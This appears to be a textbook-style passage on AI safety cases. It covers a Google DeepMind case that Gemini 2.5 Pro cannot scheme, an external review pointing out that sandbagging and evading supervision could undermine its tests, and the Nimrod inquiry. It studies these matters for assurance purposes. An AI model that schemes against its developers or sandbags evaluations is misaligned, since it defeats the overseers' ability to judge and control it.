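Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. They ask two checkers about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both checkers accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two checkers that both accept the false statement and reject the true one from two that are right.

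### How a safety case joins the evidence

A company with several layers of protection still has to explain why they are enough. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation, railways and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual structure. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is facts that readers can trust, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good case also states its assumptions and the conditions that would invalidate it.

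The table applies this to the learned driving system described earlier, whose fallback was to brake as hard as possible.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 20 metres per second, the car stops before hitting a stationary obstacle |
| Argument | A switching program brakes when an obstacle is less than 45 metres ahead, and the car needs about 44 metres to stop |
| Evidence | A proof of the switching rule, brake tests and sensor tests |
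| Assumptions | The road is dry, and the sensor detects every obstacle in time |
| Conditions that void the case | Rain, worn brakes, a higher top speed or a change to the switching program |

Setting out the parts in this way makes the weakest one easier to find. Even if the proof of the switching rule is perfect, a car whose sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000 can still hit that obstacle. Listing the parts also shows what kind of assurance each one has. The switching rule has a mathematical proof, the brakes have test results, and the sensor may have only a signed form.

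Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to write for modern AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, so a developer may only be able to argue that the model is no worse than whatever it replaces. An application may also use another company's model, which that company can change without notice.

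### Google DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues goals against its developers' wishes. They argued that even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had bad goals, it lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by scheming inside the company.

Phuong and colleagues argued that to cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic understanding of its own situation. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not good enough at either. The researchers set the standard for hiding this high because they reasoned that ordinary supervision prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar supervision would need similar skill.

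Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They praised the argument's clear structure and published tests but raised three main objections.

One concern was that the tests could not support such a broad conclusion. Nine of the 11 tests of situational understanding checked essentially the same ability, and only two of the five tests of hiding gave meaningful support. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The tests mostly examined the model alone, while a working system may have tools, memory and instructions that supply information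 the model lacks.

No one had ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) either. Sandbagging could invalidate both sets of tests, which makes it a common-cause failure in the argument itself. The fact that the model would need both abilities may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

The reviewers also challenged the comparison with employees. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample to the idea that ordinary supervision prevents severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because the reviewers set the threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion. Neither case involved scheming, but the headline claim seemed to cover any severe harm, with no mention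 of scheming. The reviewers added that AI systems work faster than people can check them, and that many copies of one model can make the same mistake.

They still objected that nearly all the evidence concerned the model rather than the company. Test results do not show that the company will control later updates, protect its testing software from the model, or keep supervising when that becomes expensive.

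Barrett and colleagues concluded that the case had important gaps, and that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision. They did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm, and they said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or meant it as research. If it was research, the absence of some engineering documents is a much less serious fault, but the mismatch between the evidence and the conclusion still matters.

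### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

Leveson, who had tested the 27 programs with Knight, later became a prominent critic of safety cases in works such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. One of Leveson's main objections, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), is confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

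The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire while flying over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech by the judge who led the inquiry. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft with an independent adviser, QinetiQ. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

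*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* warns of a "paperwork culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

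But the inquiry did not reject safety cases. Haddon-Cave found that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss (reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, and Haddon-Cave welcomed its plans for a new approach to safety cases.

Defenders make a similar distinction between the method and its misuse. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find the risk of confirmation bias credible, but they say some other criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. A safety specialist in the online discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* saw no systematic difference between how assessors approach safety cases and civil aviation certification. That is only one person's experience, and the same bias could affect both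 kinds of assessment.

A stronger reply is that a written case lets others criticize its assumptions. Barrett and colleagues could challenge the comparison with employees because Google DeepMind had published it. Phuong and colleagues had themselves listed several of the weaknesses, including that AI systems might act too fast for people to supervise.

This reply works only if someone tries to refute the safety case. The Nimrod team had an independent adviser, and the case still missed the fire risk. Barrett and colleagues followed a suggestion of Leveson's and set out to show that the system was not safe to use. They also recommend that reviewers list the dangers themselves before reading the developer's list, so that they don't simply adopt the developer's view of what could go wrong. A company could pay such reviewers for their time, whatever they conclude, and publish its answers to their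 objections.

### Keeping a case current

A safety case describes a system at a particular time. Google DeepMind's safety case covered the tested models' immediate successors for four months, but Barrett and colleagues objected that this limit did not depend on anything measurable. A fixed period is risky because developers keep trying to make models more useful by improving their planning and understanding of context, and those improvements can also give a model the abilities that the case says it lacks.

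The reviewers want each safety case to list the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores, a wider release or a newly discovered threat. Adding tools or memory should count too, even if the model stays the same. The developer would also record near misses and unusual behaviour during use and check whether they contradict the case's assumptions.

A safety case links each claim to its evidence, so a change to the system does not always mean redoing the whole case. Suppose the car's owner fits new tyres, and tests show that its braking deceleration has fallen from 5 metres per second squared to 4. At 20 metres per second the car needs at least 50 metres to stop, so braking 45 metres from an obstacle is too late. The engineer has to change the distance in the switching program and repeat the proof, but the sensor tests remain valid. If the company replaces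 only the learned driving software, the proof still holds as long as the new software cannot accelerate the car harder than the proof assumed.

Lee and colleagues propose software that automates these links. It would record every version of the case, connect its claims to current test and monitoring results, and let an outside body check that the evidence is complete. Such software can flag that a sepsis alarm's catch rate has fallen below the figure in its safety case, but it can't determine whether the original argument was sound or identify a danger that nobody included.

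Changes that another company makes are the hardest to track. If a hospital builds a service on a supplier's language model, the supplier may update the model and void the hospital's safety case without the hospital knowing. The hospital can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and it can regularly run its own tests to detect unannounced ones. It also needs to decide beforehand what happens when the safety case lapses. If staff have no other way to do the work, they will probably keep using the system while someone updates the safety case.
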